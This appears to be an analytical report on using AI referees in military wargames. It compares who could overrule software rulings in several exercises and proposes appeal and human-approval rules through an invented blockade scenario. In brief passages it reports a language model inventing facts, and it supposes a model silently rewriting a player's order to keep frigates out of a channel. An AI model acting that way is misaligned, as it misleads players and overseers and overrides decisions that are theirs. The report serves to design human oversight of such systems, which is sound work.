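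The U.S. Air Force also says in *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) that its human-machine system keeps human judgement "central to planning and adjudication" and lets users inspect the assumptions behind results. These claims could be true even if a simulation calculates every engagement, as long as someone can change the result. People might review every loss, review only the surprising ones, or choose the simulation's settings beforehand and accept its results. The Air Force could fairly call any of these human judgement, but a player who objects to a ruling would have a very different chance of getting it changed under each.

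The public account doesn't specify which of these happened at GE 26. It doesn't say how many rulings people changed, or mention any errors, disputes or delays. The slides list event logging and traceability among the system's features, so leaving out these details is a choice about what to publish. If the log works as the service describes, someone could count the changed rulings in an afternoon.

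C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a day of war takes 8.6 seconds. Nobody on a Battle Watch could make a decision in that time, so the simulation would have to stop for people, follow instructions they had written in advance or make the tactical decisions itself. GE 26 completed just over six 24-hour moves in two weeks, so its speed probably still depended on how quickly people made decisions.

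The slides say the system cuts the time to develop a wargame or war plan by 70% to 80%, but they don't give the original time. Elsewhere they say a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months. Heckmann (2026) quotes Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, as saying it takes six months to a year to work out the two sides and how the game would play. A 75% cut would reduce the slides' estimate to between three and four and a half months, and Lawhead's to between six weeks and three months.

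### Who overruled whom

The exercises fall into a rough order by how much authority the software had over rulings.

| Exercise | Software's part in rulings | Who could change a ruling | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global 21 | A simulation helped to rule on finding and tracking some ships; language models had no part | Referees | None |
| Pacific Strategy | A language model drafted losses and recommended other results | Instructors | Removed invented facts; altered results for teaching |
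| *Rasputitsa*, with people | A language model helped with rulings | Not stated | None |
| Command and General Staff College | A language model ruled, and officers checked | The officers playing | Raised enemy lethality; enforced the rule against unordered moves |
| GE 26 | A simulation calculated every engagement | Not stated, beyond a general claim of human judgement | None |
| *Rasputitsa*, AI alone | AI decided | Nobody | None |

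No public account documents an AI ruling that stood after a human player objected to it. In the only documented overrides, people corrected the software. The one phase in which AI clearly decided alone had no human players.

Giving a person the final say over rulings is less reassuring than it seems, because that person can also use it to uphold the software. Suppose a student at the War College says that the carrier could have arrived in time, and an instructor checks with the model and rules that it couldn't. The ruling is formally the instructor's, but unless the instructor judged the question independently, the model's output determined it. None of these accounts reports how many objections players made or how many succeeded.

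The organisers wrote all the main accounts. C4ISRNET's article on WarMatrix relies on the Air Force's press release, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Command and General Staff College's instructors built the tool they were judging, and they want every planning exercise at the college to use AI by default from the 2026–27 academic year. Criticism from these instructors, from the War College about Ask Sage and from the Naval War College about MAGE is more convincing than their praise, because none of these organisers had much to gain from reporting faults.

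Claims can also change when one organiser repeats another's. Small Wars Journal credits the War College with using language models for "ethical adjudication, preventing biases". The War College's staff describe a model that recommended outcomes, estimated losses and sometimes made things up, and they report no test for bias.

Even a full count of corrections would be hard to interpret. If officers changed five of 200 rulings, the model may have been very good or the officers may have been in a hurry. Organisers could find out by planting ten errors, such as a ship that sails after it has sunk, and counting how many the officers catch in their 90 seconds.

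## Rules for limiting an AI referee's authority

In the recent military exercises, people usually made the final decision on rulings, but the organisers' accounts don't describe a formal way for players to appeal when they think the software is wrong. Handbooks and practitioners offer plenty of advice that could fill that gap, but most of it comes from experience with human referees, and researchers have tested very little of it.

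### Advice written for human referees

The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre, which writes guidance for the German armed forces, tells referees in its *Wargaming Handbook* to make rulings quickly and consistently and communicate them transparently. Players can then act with confidence and trust the results. The centre allows exceptions when delay, secrecy or unequal treatment is a deliberate part of the game. For example, a headquarters that has lost its radio links should have to wait for news.

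The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) acknowledges a trade-off between speed and openness. This trade-off still applies to a language model because, although it can write out its reasons in seconds, someone has to read them.

Consistency is the easiest part of the advice to test. Epstein's AI referees were much more consistent when they started from odds calculated by a formula than when they ruled freely. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should therefore give the referee agreed starting odds.

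Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, add that players must know the rules before they decide, and must hear of any change before their next decision. Otherwise, good decisions fail for arbitrary reasons and players become discouraged. They base this argument on the purpose of a wargame, not on an experiment. It applies strongly to a language model that makes rulings at its own discretion, because its standards can change between turns without notice.

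In *Wargame Pathologies*, a report for the US Navy research organisation CNA, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) recommend documenting a game's models so that referees and analysts can understand the assumptions. They warn that if a model is opaque, players may refuse to believe a correct result, or referees may trust a wrong one. They also describe how a simple air combat model, built to supply inputs for a game about logistics, can end up deciding a game about air combat.

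A language model has no list of assumptions to document, but organisers can record its instructions, its version, the material it received and the reasons it writes for each ruling. Epstein's adjudication statement already covers much of this. The written reasons may not be what produced the ruling. Weuve and colleagues drew on their own experience of failed games and describe their approach as not strictly scientific.

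The UK Ministry of Defence gives the most detailed advice on challenging a ruling. Its handbook covers games about changing what people believe or do, where even experts disagree about what would work. It recommends assessing how much confidence each ruling deserves, comparing rulings reached by different methods, and having a red team challenge them. Here "red team" means a group that looks for flaws in the organisers' thinking, not the adversary cell. The ministry's case studies show that organisers can use these methods, but not that the methods improve rulings.

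An AI referee's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this assessment. The models on Epstein's panel could answer "not sure" but never did. It would be safer to ask people how confident they are, or to have the AI make the ruling several times.

Objections are easier to settle when they include a probability. Major Tom Mouat, who commands the British military's wargaming school, suggests in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) that when someone calls an outcome "definite" or "impossible", the referee should ask for a percentage. He notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. Asking for a percentage is useful with language models too, since "the convoy will probably get through" could mean 55% or 90%.

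Mouat lists voting as one method of adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence suggests hidden votes by a diverse group to reduce bias. An organiser could combine these ideas by asking three people to write down the odds separately and using the median. Epstein's panel of models worked in a similar way, but it is weak evidence of how consistent three people would be.

### The dispute over automated rulings

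Supporters of automation want faster, consistent rulings and more games. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) reports that critics consider the Naval War College's methods outdated and expect computer models to make its results more valid.

The shortage of good referees is a strong argument for automation. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) notes that the military often depends on scarce wargaming expertise. Human experts also don't always agree with each other. In *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) give the programme for a Naval War College forum, which includes a talk subtitled "SME-on-SME Violence in War Games" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). A table of odds gives consistent odds, and organisers can test it on hundreds of moves before anyone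 plays.

Language models that rule freely lack the consistency of tables and simulations, though a table with wrong odds gives the same wrong answer every time. Speed is less valuable than it looks if players use the extra turns to make hasty decisions.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar argue that more precise rulings rarely improve a wargame, because a game's value lies in how people respond to the unexpected. If a human referee rules that a carrier survives a missile attack, players can question the reasoning and the referee can change the result. But people often accept a computer's answer without question, especially when it comes with detailed charts. Players may also try to beat the algorithm instead of the enemy. The Naval War College's games between the world wars were very simple, yet Admiral Nimitz later said they had covered everything that happened in the war with Japan except the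 kamikaze attacks.

A referee's rulings have to be plausible, but they needn't be precise. Raising a move's chance of success from 55% to 60% changes the result only one time in twenty. But players can show how they respond to losing a carrier only if the referee will sink one, and the lesson is misleading if no real attack would have succeeded.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar also describe the human referee too favorably. Players can debate a referee's reasoning only if the referee explains it and they dare to object. Mouat's list of methods includes "Senior Officer Present", which presumably means that the highest-ranking person in the room decides, and few captains would argue with that person. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar give no figures for how often people defer to software in wargames, so it is hard to compare that danger with the danger of deferring to a human referee.

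The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar would run simulations before a game so that experts could agree on the odds of common engagements, which referees would then look up during play. They would also let software help work out which sensors can detect which forces, because this is mostly physics. ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) likewise calls for AI to remove technical barriers to realism, not to replace human decisions.

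Ellison and Shepherd limit AI to a supporting role as long as wargames exist mainly to assess and improve human decision-making. That is a good reason to keep human players, but it doesn't require a human referee. They also want players to know the rules in advance, which suits a published table better than an expert's free judgement. It makes sense for software to apply the agreed rules and for people to judge moves that the rules don't cover.

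### One disputed move

The blockade crisis, with invented details and times, can show how this division would work. A language model referees a game day of six 80-minute turns. Each of the three cells makes four moves per turn, so the model issues twelve rulings per turn.

In the third turn, Red sends ten tankers towards the port at night. Blue's players order two frigates to anchor in the only deep channel. The model writes that the frigates stay outside the channel because anchoring there would endanger shipping, and gives them a 30% chance of stopping the convoy. The software rolls a number from 1 to 100, and the frigates succeed if it is 30 or less. The roll is 52, so the tankers get through.

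Blue objects that it ordered the frigates into the channel and that their odds there would be much better than 30%. When asked to reply, Red says that Blue's government would never block a foreign port's only channel. These three complaints concern an altered order, the odds and role-play, and the organiser needs a different rule for each.

Ordinary software can count frigates, measure distances and apply odds from an agreed table without a person's approval. A person should have to approve any ruling that forbids, rewrites or reverses a player's order, as well as the odds for any move the table doesn't cover. To catch rulings that change an order, the organisers could have the model enter each unit's position on a form, which ordinary software would compare with the players' orders. If Blue ordered a unit into the channel and the model recorded it outside, the software would hold the ruling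 before any player saw it.

The organiser could instead have a person approve every ruling. At three minutes per ruling, this would take 36 minutes per turn, or 3 hours and 36 minutes of an eight-hour day. If only a quarter of the rulings needed approval, the daily total would fall to 54 minutes.

**Who may reverse a ruling.** The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre wants referees to settle complicated cases with the game director, who shouldn't also be a referee. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the practitioner James Moorhouse argues that when a senior player objects in front of everyone, somebody with enough standing has to make the decision and defend it. A model has no such standing, though it can draft the ruling.

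In this game, a human referee restores Blue's order, which takes no expertise because the move sheet is clear. Three people outside the player cells then each write down the odds for two frigates in the channel. They choose 45%, 60% and 70%, so the median is 60%.

The organiser shouldn't ask the same model to reconsider its ruling. If each new reading had an independent 15% chance of changing the result, a player who asked for four new readings would get at least one different answer nearly half the time, and would probably call that one the correct ruling.

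The appeal must also keep the original roll. With odds of 60%, a roll of 52 is a success, so the frigates stop the convoy. If every failed move could be rolled again on appeal, a move with a 30% chance of success would really have a 51% chance. The three judges should choose the odds before they learn the roll, because anyone who knew it was 52 would know which estimates would save the convoy.

To appeal a ruling, a cell's leader submits a short form stating the order, the part of the ruling that seems wrong and the odds the cell thinks are right. Mouat warns against players who decide that a game is bad because they lost, and losing isn't a ground for appeal. Each cell may appeal against the odds twice a day. Complaints that the referee altered an order don't count towards this limit, because players shouldn't have to use up an appeal to restore their own decision.

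The judges don't see who wrote the form, so the writer's rank influences them less. In a closed game, they would also hear Red's reply in private, since it might reveal the convoy's route.

**How long an appeal may last.** A matrix game that RAND designed for the US Marine Corps, described by the UK Ministry of Defence, is a useful model for keeping appeals short. Each side has only a few minutes to prepare, then gives three reasons for or against a move. The team making the move may then answer the objections. The judges adjust the move's difficulty according to the arguments, and dice decide the result.

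The Marines hold this debate before the result is decided, which is fairer than an appeal because nobody yet knows who will lose. But at ten minutes each, debates on all twelve moves would take two hours, longer than the 80-minute turn. The blockade game therefore allows the debate only on appeal and limits it to ten minutes.

While the ruling is under review, control tells all three cells that no reliable report has come from the channel, and they plan without one, as real commanders often have to. Halting the game would leave every player idle. Letting the ruling stand would keep them playing, but Red might spend the fuel from tankers that never arrived, and control would then have to undo Red's next move as well as the ruling.

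If the ten minutes run out, the player's order and the referee's odds both stand unchanged. This default gives neither side a reason to keep talking. Weuve and colleagues mention a related unwritten rule of games, that a losing player can't avoid defeat by refusing to take a turn.

**Who settles complaints about role-play.** People are playing Blue, so they decide what its government would dare to do. Red's complaint goes into the record for the discussion after the game but doesn't change the move. If software were playing Blue, the director could stop an implausible move under the five-minute rule for disputes between agents. Moorhouse finds that a Red move dismissed with "that would never happen" is often one of the more useful results of the day, if someone writes it down. A referee who enforced plausibility strictly would lose many of these moves.

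| Choice | Rule in this game | Cost in time | Cost in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's authority | Counts, distances and agreed odds | Three minutes for each ruling that needs a person | A table and a person may judge similar moves differently |
| Reversal | One referee for altered orders, three judges for odds | Three people leave other work for up to ten minutes | Another three judges might choose different odds |
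| Appeal | A form, with two appeals against odds per cell | About two minutes for the cell's leader | A cell with no appeals left has to accept a bad ruling |
| Time limit | Ten minutes | At most an hour a day for appeals against odds | Judges may treat a complicated case too hastily |
| Meanwhile | No report from the channel | Control writes a second briefing | One dispute leaves all cells with less information than usual |
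| Role-play | A human player's choice stands | A minute to record the complaint | People may play the same government differently from turn to turn |

Appeals create another inconsistency, because only players who dislike a ruling will appeal. Red may have lost a similar move at 30% in the second turn and said nothing. Control should therefore announce that 60% now applies to both sides, as Ellison and Shepherd's rule about changes would require. A person could also check a few unchallenged rulings.

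### When the human referee is the problem

A person who can correct the software's mistakes can also replace a sound ruling with a convenient one. The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre says military staffs often choose a plan before they wargame it, so the game merely legitimises the decision. Suppose Blue's admiral has already told the government the blockade will work. A human referee who knows this may find reasons to reverse every ruling that lets a tanker through.

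The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance could make this easier, because it gives the game controller responsibility for settling rulings so that they "support the game's objectives". That is harmless if the objective is to find out whether a blockade works, but if it is to practise a landing on a fixed date, the controller has the same reason to keep the fleet afloat as Kernan had in Millennium Challenge 2002.

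It would be safer to separate the power to judge outcomes from the power to reset the situation. The judges decide what would plausibly happen, without considering the timetable. The director may reset the situation to save the exercise, but has to announce the reset and leave the original result in the record. In the blockade game, the director could let some tankers through so that Green still had something to negotiate about, while the report stated that Blue had stopped them.

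The record should also show which side each reversal helped. If reversals were equally likely to favour either side, all five in a set of five would favour the same side about one time in 16. Such a result would be worth investigating, though it could have an innocent explanation, such as Blue being the only side that appealed.

The opposite danger is that a human referee approves whatever the software proposes. Weuve and colleagues recommend training referees to spot a model's failures, and Moorhouse warns that AI output sounds right whether or not it is. Training may not be enough when a referee has twelve rulings to read and players are waiting. The judges in the blockade game wrote down their own odds without seeing the model's 30%. This method makes passive approval impossible, but it takes longer.

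The UK Ministry of Defence gives conflicting advice on this point. For games about influence, it recommends starting with a result from fixed rules and letting the players discuss it before anyone settles the outcome. But it also lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, among the most common biases in such games. If a starting number makes people's judgments more consistent, as it did for Epstein's AI referees, it may also keep those judgments close to a wrong answer.

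An organiser could test in an afternoon whether a model's estimates influence human referees. Twenty referees would each estimate the chance that the same disputed move succeeds, but only half would first see the model's estimate of 30%. If those ten averaged 40% and the others 60%, the model would be influencing the rulings even though people formally made them.
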